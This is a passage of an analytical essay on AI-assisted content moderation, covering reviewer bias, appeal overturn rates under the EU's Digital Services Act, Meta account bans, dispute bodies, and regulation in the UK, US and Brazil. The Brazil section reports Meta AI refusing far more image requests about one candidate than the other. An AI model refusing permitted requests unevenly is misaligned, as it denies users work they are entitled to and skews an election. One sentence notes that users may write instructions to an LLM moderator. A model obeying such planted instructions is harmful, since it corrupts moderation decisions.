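Human review adds less protection if the reviewer tends to accept whatever the model decided. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions about greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Requiring some participants to supply the right answer whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made them more likely to accept incorrect suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors. Paying a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

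The participants were not moderators, and reading a number from a table is very different from judging a joke. But a moderation tool can easily create the same incentive to confirm doubtful removals, especially when a reviewer is in a hurry, if confirming takes one click but reversing requires her to choose a reason and write a note.

The simplest protection for the samples that measure accuracy is to hide the model's answer from the reviewer. In everyday review, this would also hide useful information, such as the line of the policy that the post may have broken. The tool could instead ask the reviewer for a quick judgement before showing her the model's reasons. This would take longer, but the company could see how often she changes her mind and in which direction.

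Using another copy of the same model as the reviewer is worse, because it may repeat the original mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 removals are wrong, and the reviewer makes the same error on half of those 100. It will find only 50 wrong removals and report a precision of 95%, when the true figure is 90%. If an update then raises the number of wrong removals to 150 per 1,000, and the reviewer repeats all of the additional 50 errors, true precision will fall to 85% but the reported figure will stay at 95%, however large the sample is.

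Pinterest reduces this risk by keeping its labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules. People can also make the same mistakes as the system. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the staff who measure a system often use the same rulebook and tools as the system itself. If the staff and the system misread a policy in the same way, the sampled precision will be too high and users will lose appeals they should win, so neither check will reveal the mistake. Varied reviewers and fresh test posts make this less likely but can't rule it out.

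### The dispute over staffing at Meta

Meta promised in March 2026 to evaluate every model continuously after launch, watch for unexpected changes in performance and adjust the models quickly when problems arise. It said people would monitor the systems and that it planned to strengthen a team of experts in its rules.

Employees gave *The Guardian* a very different picture in November. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to the newspaper's report, which Heer (2026) quotes in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*. According to Dupré, another had repeatedly tried to contact certain teams about a problem, only to find they no longer existed. Employees also said it had become harder for users to get mistakes fixed.

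Meta replied that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people and find more violations, and that users can appeal. It also denied enforcing its rules according to people's politics. Its reply answers the complaint about accuracy, at least on average, but not the one about staffing, because a model that does better than human reviewers in a test can still develop a fault that nobody is available to investigate.

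Large platforms have employed tens of thousands of reviewers, but the weekly sampling described above would take about 290 people. Meta could therefore cut most of its reviewers and still monitor its systems well, if it kept enough speakers of each language and enough engineers to respond to alarms.

The employees' accounts suggest that Meta may have lost some of those people, but they don't show which teams shrank or whether the cuts affected the staff who label samples. Some evidence does favour Meta. The company says it fixed the bug that doubled its false positives in late 2025 after a very brief period, and it found the mistake in the No Kings suspension within about an hour. But the first case came before the March announcement, and the second involved a famous account on the day of a national protest, so neither shows how long a fault in Kiswahili would last. If Meta did cut its monitoring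 staff, it might record fewer faults because fewer people were looking for them.

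## What user appeals can and cannot correct

People harmed by a moderation fault may notice it even when the company's own checks miss it. A user whose post has disappeared knows what she meant by it and has a stronger reason to complain than any hired labeller. But she first needs a notice that the platform has acted and an explanation of which rule it applied and why. She can then ask the platform to reconsider through an internal appeal. If that fails, she can take the case to an independent body through outside dispute settlement, without going to court.

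### Notice and appeal rights in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms, made all of these legal rights for users in the EU. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why and disclose any use of software in the decision. It must also tell the user that she can challenge the decision through the platform's own appeals, a dispute settlement body or a court, as Eder, Russo and colleagues explain in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*.

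Article 20 lets a user file an internal appeal against a removal or a ban, and lets someone who reported a post appeal if the platform left it up. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the platform must give a reasoned reply and must reverse a restriction if the appeal shows it was unjustified. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means".

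This rule still allows the original removal to be fully automatic, and it doesn't specify how much a person must do on appeal. A reviewer who spends three seconds confirming a model's recommendation might satisfy the wording while adding little protection. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a person did. *Rights Without Reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, found highly uniform processing times on TikTok and X and took them as a sign of automated decisions that the platforms hadn't labelled. The suspicion is reasonable, but staff who work through a queue in batches could also produce uniform times.

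Article 21 of the Digital Services Act covers dispute settlement by outside bodies. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be independent of the platforms, and users pay little or nothing to use them. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine. The bodies can't issue binding decisions, but platforms have to engage with them in good faith.

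### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that the platform or an outside body reverses. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 20% of the wrongly affected users appeal and 2% of the others do, the platform receives 200 appeals against wrong removals and 180 against correct ones. Reviewers who never make a mistake will overturn 200 of the 380, or about 53%. Yet only 10% of the removals were wrong, and 800 wrong removals stay in place because nobody appealed them.

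The gap between 10% and 53% depends on who appeals:

odds that an appealed removal was wrong = odds that any removal was wrong × (appeal rate of wrongly affected users ÷ appeal rate of the others)

In this example, wrongly affected users are ten times as likely to appeal, so the odds that a removal was wrong rise from 1:9 among all removals to 10:9 among appealed ones. An outsider who knows only the overturn rate can't calculate the error rate from it. An overturn rate of 53% would imply an error rate of about 1% if wrongly affected users were a hundred times as likely to appeal, and 53% if both groups were equally likely to appeal. To measure the two appeal rates, the company would have to check a random sample of removals, which would already give it the error rate.

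In every row below, the platform makes the same 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 removals.

| Situation | Appeals | Overturned | Overturn rate | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 380 | 200 | 53% | 800 |
| Everyone is a quarter as likely to appeal | 95 | 50 | 53% | 950 |
| Users who broke the rules appeal twice as often | 560 | 200 | 36% | 800 |
| Reviewers miss half of the mistakes they see | 380 | 100 | 26% | 900 |

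The lowest overturn rate in the table belongs to the platform with the worst reviewers. A company that rejected every appeal would score 0%.

Real overturn rates vary about as widely. Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally in the DSA's first two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). For the second half of 2025 alone, Kieran Maynard's *DSA appeals* reports a rate of 39.1%, or 17.7 million of 45.3 million, counting partial reversals. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints and didn't disclose how they ended. YouTube was already reinstating videos on appeal in 2020, so some of the reversals that the Commission credits to the law would have happened without it.

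Complaints about posts that a platform refused to remove have succeeded much less often. HateAid found that 24% of its internal complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025, according to *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a question to the European Commission from a member of the European Parliament (Arimont, 2026). The drop could mean that platforms made better first decisions in 2025 or that they reviewed complaints less carefully. HateAid also reports that, after it had exhausted every remedy, platforms had removed only 57% of the content it had reported as illegal.

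Missed violations are harder to appeal. A platform that overlooks a scam sends nobody a notice, so someone has to find the post and report it before there is a decision to appeal. HateAid's staff struggled to follow up on their reports because some platforms gave no reference numbers and some had no internal complaint procedure.

### Account bans at Meta

A wrongful ban can do more harm than a wrongly deleted post, because the user can lose her business. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English on Facebook and Instagram, where they had nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. As Constantin recounts from a *New York Times* investigation, Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta informed her by automated reply that she could not request another review.

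Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta staff on LinkedIn, but these efforts failed until a newspaper intervened. If the hackers posted such material, Meta's software may have classified the posts correctly while the ban applied to the wrong person. An appeal that only rechecked the posts would then have upheld the ban.

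More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Some signers probably did break the rules, and no public count separates wrongful bans from deserved ones. Complaints began well before the Hansons' case. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025 and had received more than 14,000 requests about them by March 2026, across all the platforms it covers.

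Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's older tools, not its new AI, had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. His reply answers the charge that language models caused these bans, but not the complaint about the appeals. Meta said in March 2026 that people would keep a key role in the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over lost accounts. Constantin describes the same announcement as giving AI more power over appeals, and says Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did this work.

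Both descriptions could be accurate, since people can play a key role in appeals even if software rejects most of them before a person sees them. A user who gets a standard rejection cannot find out whether a person read her appeal.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

The Oversight Board's charter still does not allow it to hear complaints from banned users. Its first decision on an account ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), came from a case that Meta referred. Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after the user posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. In June 2026 the Board agreed with the ban.

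That made it a poor test of wrongful bans, but it revealed a serious failure to act on threats. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. After their first request, Meta removed a different post that insulted her, and it reviewed the threatening bullseye posts only after their second. Like Rodney, the journalist got help through people she could reach, and the Board noted that anyone without such connections would have had no recourse.

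The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, mostly from people who had lost accounts. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material and had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls this evidence anecdotal. People with a grievance are also much more likely to write in, so the comments can't show how common wrongful bans are. But if Meta did reject an appeal within moments, nobody can have read it carefully.

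Some press reports describe the Board as having made recommendations. In fact it made no formal ones, because the case was a pilot, and instead set out principles for the whole industry:

- Users should get a clear notice of the rule they broke, the role of automation and the ways to appeal, and should still be able to see this after losing the account.
- They should be able to explain themselves in writing, and people should review the borderline cases first.
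- Platforms should publish how many accounts they disable, broken down by rule, region and language, and separate bans for a single violation from bans for repeated ones.

The Board also warned against sending appeals back through the same automated process, and it found that Instagram has hardly any penalties between blocking live broadcasts and permanently disabling an account. This makes each mistake more harmful, because a wrongly banned user can't wait out a suspension. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the decision and said it would review the Board's proposals.

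### Results from Europe's dispute settlement bodies

Users in the EU can appeal a ban or a content removal to a body outside the company. The largest set of published results is in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, accepted about 12,400 and decided 10,285 of them.

Users won 88% of those decisions, but mostly by default. If a platform doesn't hand over the disputed content within 30 days, the Centre may rule for the user without seeing it. It made 7,378 default decisions. It reviewed the content in the other 2,907 cases, overturning the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) and upholding it in 1,193. An earlier figure, that the Centre had overturned more than three-quarters of decisions, also combined default rulings with rulings on reviewed content, as a summary by the Stanford Center for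 Internet and Society shows.

| Dispute | Decided after review | Overturned after review | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | over 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Platform removed content | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Platform suspended the account | fewer than 150 | 35% | roughly 5,000 |

Even the reviewed cases aren't a representative sample of moderation decisions. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the disputes about content left up, and they presumably chose posts they thought they could win. Platforms also influence the sample by deciding which content to supply. The 35% figure for suspended accounts could be far from the true rate if platforms supplied content mainly when it was easy to find or clearly broke the rules.

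The system sometimes worked well for users who did get a review. A photographer in Czechia complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March. The Centre takes 65 days on average, which is tolerable for a photograph but too long for a campaign page suspended a week before an election.

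User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, reports higher figures. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, and in 72.1% of those it reviewed substantively. In disputes about restricted content, it based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those went in the user's favour. Eder and colleagues, who published these figures, work for User Rights or for a company that sells moderation software and advice, so they have an interest in the system's success.

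The system may also give dispute bodies a reason to favor users. Users choose which body hears their case and platforms pay the fees, so a body that often sided with platforms might lose its customers. The DSA counters this by requiring that members' pay not depend on the outcome. Appeals Centre Europe upheld 41% of the platform decisions it reviewed, so it does not rule for every user.

Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee that the platform will change its decision. User Rights found that the final outcome matched its recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe had issued more than 1,000 rulings on the three groups' complaints but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

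Suspended users fare worst in appeals. Hughes (2026), the Centre's chief executive, writes in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that platforms are usually "unable or unwilling" to supply the post behind a suspension. Sometimes a platform claims it can't find the post, or sends only the text of the user's profile. Some platforms argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21. Technical problems plausibly explain part of this, since tracing a ban through several old systems can be difficult. But platforms also have little incentive to cooperate. A platform that sends nothing loses the case, but it can ignore the ruling and leave the user without her account. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are negotiating common standards that might fix this.

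The bodies also exclude some of the people who most need them. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so a European in Rodney's position would be ineligible on both counts. Hungary's dispute body has rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after it was hacked.

The Centre judges only whether a platform followed its own policies, including any human rights exceptions to them. The Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced a platform's own terms rather than the law. When the rule is the problem, as with Meta's rule on internal organs in the Al-Shifa case, a user can lose an appeal even though everyone applied the rule correctly.

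### Context that only the user can supply

An appeal is most useful when it adds information that the first decision lacked. On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta gave users the option to say why they had posted something. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten of those appealing used the option. According to the Oversight Board, one in three of them (roughly 1.9 million) chose "it was a joke" and one in five (roughly 1.1 million) said they wanted to raise awareness.

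These numbers are strong evidence that users will supply context if a platform makes it easy, but they aren't evidence that the context was true, because people who post real hatred also claim to be joking. The Board didn't report how many of these appeals succeeded or whether Meta's decisions became more accurate.

Such a claim is evidence of a mistake only if wrongly affected users make it more often than other users who appeal. In the earlier example, an appealed removal had a 53% chance of being wrong. Suppose that 60% of the wrongly affected users who appeal say they were joking, but only 30% of the others do. The claim then doubles the odds that the removal was wrong, raising the chance to 69%. If everyone learns to choose "joke", the reviewer can infer nothing from the claim. A written explanation is harder to fake convincingly, since the user has to say what the joke was. An LLM moderator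 could also process the explanation along with the post, though some users would certainly try to write instructions to the model instead of reasons.

Warning users before they post can prevent some removals. Meta now warns people when its software detects a possible violation in a draft, so that they can rephrase it. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered the warning. Some users will have removed an insult, but others may have cut a harmless sentence that the software flagged by mistake, and they would have had no decision to appeal.

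### Whether appeals can govern a mass system

The legal scholar evelyn douek has made the best-known case against relying on appeals. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), she starts from the premise that enforcing rules at this scale can only be a matter of probability. Platforms will always make mistakes, she argues, so they have to decide which kinds to prefer. The threshold trade-off supports this, and few of her critics would dispute it.

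Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that the most important decisions come before any individual case. These "upstream" decisions, as she calls them, would include where to set a threshold or which languages to staff. When Meta lowered its thresholds for content from Israel and Gaza in 2023, it in effect decided thousands of later cases at once. The user who posted the Al-Shifa video could appeal its removal but not the threshold.

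She also argues that appeals give a distorted picture of the system because they cover only contested decisions. The overturn-rate example supports this argument.

She also argues that correcting individual errors leaves their causes in place. For example, Meta reversed 210 removals of the Colombian cartoon but kept the image in its match bank. The breast cancer picture is a counterexample, because that single case led Meta to improve its detection of similar posts. But that improvement required the Oversight Board's involvement, and the Board hears very few cases.

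From this, douek concludes that lawmakers are wrong to treat moderators as judges and give users ever more procedural rights. She calls the result "accountability theater," in which companies appear answerable while nobody examines the choices that matter. She would have regulators oversee moderation as they oversee a large bureaucracy, by imposing continuing duties that cover the whole system.

Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, replied in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). Much of her article disputes whether scholars ever held the court-like view that douek attacks, but that dispute doesn't affect the premises above. Her more important objection is that douek presents a false choice, because individual decisions are part of the system. She argues that treating them as a distraction could undo protections that advocates fought hard to win. Klonick also distrusts the alternative,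 a government agency with power over the least visible parts of how platforms handle speech.

Another reply is that a platform owes a banned user its reasons and a real chance to answer them because it has done something serious to her in particular, whether or not appeals improve the system. Hanson says Meta took away her livelihood for something she didn't do. Her claim would be just as strong if Meta's overall error rate fell by 13% that year. Courts likewise hear a wrongly convicted man's appeal without first asking how accurate convictions are on average.

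I find no premise in Douek's argument that refutes this reply, since she mainly addresses what makes a system better, not what a company owes one person.

Her premises raise the question of cost, because a company can't spend the same money on both hearing appeals and finding faults. The sums are smaller than they might seem. If a person spent one minute on each of the 165 million appeals that the Commission counted, the work would take about 750 full-time staff two years, across every platform in the EU. Careful review of a disputed ban would take much longer than a minute, but bans are a small part of the total.

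Appeals can also correct far more mistakes than the ones users appeal, if the company looks for the cause of each one. Suppose the 1,000 wrong removals in the earlier example came from 20 faults that each affected 50 users. If one in five wrongly affected users appeals, the chance that nobody appeals about a particular fault is about one in 70,000. A company that traced every successful appeal to its fault, and restored all the posts removed for the same reason, would fix nearly all 1,000 mistakes instead of 200. If the mistakes had no causes in common, it would still fix only 200.

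Appeals are much less likely to reveal a fault when the people it affects seldom appeal. If a fault affects 50 users and each has only a 1% chance of appealing, perhaps because the form isn't in their language, there is a 60% chance that none of them will appeal and the company won't learn of the fault this way.

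## How regulators, courts and independent bodies oversee moderation systems

Appeals can reveal a fault only if people file them, but a regulator can ask a company how its whole system performs, including in languages whose speakers rarely complain. There are four main tools for this.

| Tool | Who produces the evidence | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published statistics | The platform | Volumes, and error rates averaged over months | Faults in groups that the figures don't separate |
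| Risk assessment | The platform | Harms the company expects and its plans to reduce them | Faults that nobody at the company thought of |
| Independent audit | An outside firm that the platform pays | Whether the company's checks exist and work as described | Faults that come and go between audits |
| Researchers' data access | Outside researchers | Error rates that the company never measured | Anything the platform has deleted or may withhold |

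### System-level duties in the European Union

The DSA uses all four. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking them.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to publish yearly reports on their moderation, with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their software. Under Article 42, very large platforms must report every six months and break these indicators down by official language of the member states. Meta's global reporting is much less detailed. Its March 2026 report gives a single rate of wrongful removal for everything people post on Facebook and Instagram, and doesn't list the languages or countries affected by a bug in late 2025.

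The language rule has a large gap. Arabic and Kurdish are not official languages of any member state, and Turkish is official only in Cyprus and is not an EU working language. A platform could therefore comply with Article 42 without ever publishing an error rate for Arabic posts, even those written in Paris or Berlin.

Comparing platforms is even harder, because Article 15 doesn't say how to measure an error. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 removals were wrong, and users got 200 of them reversed. A platform that counts only successful appeals would report an error rate of 2%, while one that has people re-examine a random sample would report about 10% for the same system. The Commission has required a common template since the first reports of 2026, which helps, but the figures are comparable only if platforms also decide in the same way which removals were wrong. Small samples also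 make the rates for small languages imprecise. If reviewers check 50 removals in Estonian and find five mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%.

Platforms also send the Commission a record of each moderation decision, including whether software made it, for a public database. These records can show a sudden jump in automated removals, but not whether the removals were correct.

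Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, how their services might spread illegal content or harm elections, fundamental rights or children, including the part their moderation systems play. They must then reduce these risks by reasonable and effective means. They must also carry out a new assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Handing half of all human review requests to language models seems to me to meet that test, but the platform is the first to decide whether it does.

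These assessments treat wrongful removals as a risk in their own right because the rights they cover include freedom of expression. Their weakness is that each platform writes its own and the public sees them late. Platforms completed the first round in 2023 and published it in November 2024, along with the first audits.

Article 37 requires the platform to pay for a yearly audit. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the platform other services on the same matters in the previous year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and the platform has a month to respond to any recommendations.

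In the case of the Colombian cartoon, an auditor with access to Meta's records could have checked whether two reviewers approved the image before it entered the match bank, who received the alert about the overturn rate, and what they did about it. But the DSA sets no acceptable error rate, so an auditor can confirm that a company measures its mistakes in Finnish but has no legal basis for calling a 15% error rate too high. Because the largest platforms deploy new models every day, a yearly audit has to focus on how the company tests and monitors models in general.

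Article 40 could fill some of these gaps. Regulators can order a very large platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tested them. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to request internal data to study risks in the EU. In principle, a team of Arabic speakers could request a random sample of removed posts and label it themselves, which would give the error rate that Article 42 leaves out. But the platform can object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, and it may no longer have the posts.

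Researchers' access to data has been a main subject of enforcement so far. In October 2025 the European Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to get public data, and that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't properly explain their appeals or support them with evidence. Meta disagreed. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers and partly over its verification badges and advertising archive. The Commission did not decide in any of these cases whether moderation software made too many mistakes.

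### Detection technology in the United Kingdom

The DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 comes closer to prescribing what software platforms use. Ofcom writes codes of practice, and a company that follows them counts as having met its duties. A company may use other methods if it can show that they work.

Since March 2025, the codes have called for certain services, such as high-risk file-sharing sites, to use perceptual hashing to find known images of child sexual abuse. Each service has to strike a suitable balance between precision and recall and have people check an appropriate share of the matches.

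In June 2025 Ofcom proposed extending hash matching to terrorist content and to intimate images shared without consent. It also proposed that some services use software to look for new child abuse material, grooming, fraud and encouragement of suicide, if they could find tools that were accurate, effective and free of bias. These tasks require a classifier or a language model to interpret a conversation, and such systems are unpredictable. At least at first, companies would use their own tests to decide whether a tool was accurate enough. The Act prevents Ofcom from using its codes to recommend such scanning of private messages.

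Under British law, precision and recall are considered before a company deploys certain tools, whereas the European reports give only averages of these measures after deployment.

### What the First Amendment allows in the United States

American governments have much less room to supervise moderation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered two state laws written in response to complaints that platforms silenced conservatives. The Texas law barred large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and the Florida law barred them from banning political candidates.

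The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion still gave clear guidance on main feeds such as Facebook's. A platform makes expressive choices when it decides which posts to include and exclude, much as a newspaper editor does, and a state can't override those choices because it would prefer a different balance of views. An American regulator would therefore struggle to defend an order to reinstate political posts, even ones a classifier had removed by mistake.

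In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a large language model to work out what that means. She asked whether any human has then made the expressive choice that the First Amendment protects, but left the question open. A company could answer that its staff wrote the policy and chose the model. But if Keydar and colleagues are right that a language model in effect applies millions of unwritten rules, nobody at the company chose most of those rules, and the company's answer becomes less convincing.

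The legality of transparency laws is also uncertain. The majority in *Moody* said a duty to explain individual removals is lawful only if it doesn't unduly burden the platform's own expression. Two months later, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A law modelled on Article 42 might be upheld if it required only error counts, but a company would very likely challenge it.

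### The Brazilian election dispute

In October 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) tried to supervise Meta's systems during a presidential campaign. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Senator Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on 25 October.

Martins (2026) reports in *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* that on 23 September Meta briefly stopped Lula's campaign page from running political advertisements. In its notice, Meta cited activities that broke its rules but did not specify the activities or the rules. On the same day, Meta took down an Instagram profile that had just published a popular video about scandals allegedly linked to Bolsonaro. It later reversed both decisions.

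Further complaints followed about banned accounts and posts that reached fewer people than expected. Dias (2026), who largely sides with the complaint in *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election*, writes that Lula's campaign went to the court on 10 October and accused Meta of selectively limiting the reach of posts by Lula's coalition and its allies. The campaign also complained about illegal advertisements, a network of apparently fake profiles, unlabelled AI-generated content and the chatbot Meta AI, which users said would make pictures supporting Bolsonaro but not Lula.

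Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze granted part of the request in an emergency ruling containing 17 orders, which applied until the end of the runoff. iG's *Eleições* (2026) reports that a majority of the court had backed him by 17 October, with a fine of R$500,000 for each day of disobedience. Bellizze then gave Meta 24 hours to supply missing information and doubled the daily fine.

Meta replied on 19 October, denying that it had favoured either candidate and saying it had done everything required, according to *Ao TSE, Meta nega tratamento desigual entre candidaturas presidenciais* (Pontes, 2026). It promised human review within two hours whenever software restricted advertisements from the official campaigns' accounts. The promise did not cover ordinary users whose political posts had disappeared. Instead of supplying figures on reach, Meta quoted Bellizze's own remark that electoral law guarantees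 equal rules and criteria, not equal results.

Meta also reviewed 1,204 posts reported as AI-generated content without a proper label. It removed 720 of them (about 60%) within days, found that 270 already had the right label and classed the other 214 as unrelated to the election. No outside body has published a check of whether the removals were correct.

The next day Meta announced that it had carried out the ruling, which it read as covering only advertising, according to Europa Press' *Meta anuncia que ha cumplido con las instrucciones judiciales* (2026). But the court's orders also covered how Meta recommended and distributed unpaid posts. That same day, the Oversight Board criticised the restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts and asked for more transparency and consistency, according to Meio News' *Comitê da Meta aponta falhas recorrentes no controle de conteúdo eleitoral* (2026).

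Electoral prosecutors disagreed with Meta about compliance, telling the court on 22 October that the company had not carried out all the measures. They suggested a fine but did not name a sum, according to PB Agora's *MP Eleitoral aponta que Meta não cumpriu todas as determinações do TSE* (2026). Fontes (2026) reports in *MPE pede multa à Meta por descumprir ordem do TSE* that they pointed to problems with the distribution of political content and with the AI tool. A day later, two days before the vote, the court gave Meta and X another 24-hour deadline to explain how they distributed political material. iG's *TSE dá 24h para que Meta e X expliquem envio de material* (2026) adds that the judge ordered human review of a video removed from Instagram.

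On 10 November the court unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million, for three days at the lower daily rate and six at the higher rate. The summary of the ruling in TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026) describes the orders.

| What the court ordered | What it found |
|---|---|
| Lift the wrongful restrictions on Lula's advertising account | Done |
| Deliver promotion that the campaign had paid for and not received | Done |
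| Check the labels on the 1,204 posts | Done |
| Finish investigating 255 suspected fake profiles | Done late |
| Suspend election advertisements from unauthorised buyers | Done late |
| Stop unlawfully reducing the reach of political content | Partly done, supported only by general statements |
| Have people review restrictions on the campaigns' advertising accounts | Partly done |
| Apply the same criteria to both candidates in Meta AI | Partly done |
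| Report within 48 hours on the steps taken | Not done |

The promise of human review within two hours didn't satisfy the court. The judges also complained that Meta had supplied information in a foreign language, in aggregate form or in generic declarations. About a fifth of the entries in Meta's list of suspended advertisements were incomplete.

The clearest evidence of unequal treatment came from Meta's own data on its chatbot. Before the correction, Meta AI refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other. The ruling doesn't settle the cause, but I infer that a crude name filter could have produced this gap without anyone intending it. Nearly everyone calls the president "Lula", whereas a request about his opponent might say only "Flávio", and Meta corrected the tool by making it also refuse requests that used the candidates' first names. Whatever the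 cause, a test with a few hundred ordinary requests about each candidate would have exposed the difference before the campaign.

The evidence on reach is much weaker. According to *Meta nega ao TSE distribuição enviesada de conteúdo em campanhas* (Richter, 2026), Meta said in a filing of 6 November that Bolsonaro posted less often and reached more people per post, while Lula posted more often and reached more people in total. Those figures fit a neutral system, since people may have shared Bolsonaro's posts more, but they would also fit a system that demoted every one of Lula's posts by a fifth. To tell which explanation is right, somebody would have to check the logs for demotions and compare similar posts from each side.

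The court couldn't do that, because the fast procedure for election complaints doesn't allow expert examination. It fined Meta for late, incomplete and opaque compliance and made no finding that the company meant to help a candidate. JC's *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições* (2026) reports that the inquiry into favouritism continues with no deadline, and that Meta's lawyers call the accusation false and unfounded.

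Lula's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, argued that an error that keeps hurting one side is a pattern. If six independent errors were equally likely to hurt either candidate, the chance that all six would hurt Lula is 1 in 64. But his campaign chose which errors to list, Bolsonaro's campaign had its own complaints, and several errors may have shared one cause. The argument is a good reason to order an expert examination, which would have been more useful to voters before 25 October.

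### The Oversight Board and Meta's language models

The Oversight Board can examine Meta's systems without waiting for a lawsuit. In March 2026, its co-chairs, Aswad and colleagues, responded to Meta's plans by asking for regular audits of how the models actually perform, beyond published test results. They wanted people to use the audit results to retrain the models, and companies to explain how they align the models with human rights standards. They also offered to assess Meta's systems independently.

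On 1 October the Oversight Board opened a research project on the use of language models in moderation. It invited comments on how the models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, and how to prevent bias and invented facts. It also asked about neglected languages, video and sound, appeals, and ways to test and audit these systems. The project draws on early, confidential access to Meta's new system and should lead to guidance for the whole industry.

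This access could be valuable because the Board may be the only outside body able to see how the system behaves in use, and it has six years of cases to test it with. But readers can't check the underlying data, so they will have to trust what the Board reports, and Meta may bar the Board from publishing some figures, as in the Colombian cartoon case.

Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust protects members from being punished for a particular decision, and the Board has often ruled against the company. But Meta still decides whether to keep funding the Board in the long run and what information to give it. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but not its broader recommendations. By the end of 2025, Meta had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing"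 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered, a category that includes both finished reforms and ideas Meta may later drop.

### Conditions proposed by civil society

The Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards that digital rights groups revised in 2021, say companies should use automation to find or remove content or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence in the quality and accuracy of those processes". This condition applies whether or not people also review the decisions.

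The principles give no number for "sufficiently high", which is probably wise because a match with a known child abuse image and a guess about satire need different levels of confidence. But without one, a company can always say it has met the condition. The principle would be stronger if the company had to publish its chosen error rate for each rule and language before launch, so that others could compare it with the results.

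In July 2026 EFF built on these principles with eight recommendations for companies and lawmakers:

1. Use automation to help human moderators, without replacing them.
2. Disclose when and how software takes part in decisions.
3. Audit systems regularly for bias, especially in neglected languages, vulnerable communities and conflict zones.
4. Let users appeal and explain the context, with prompt decisions by people.
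5. Regularly assess the effects of moderation on human rights and publish the results.
6. Audit outside suppliers against the same principles.
7. Avoid laws that require automated moderation, openly or in effect.
8. Avoid laws that dictate technical and design choices in order to favour or disfavour particular expression.

Several of these resemble duties in the DSA, though the third would cover Arabic, which Article 42 does not. The fourth is stricter than European law, which requires only that qualified staff supervise appeals.

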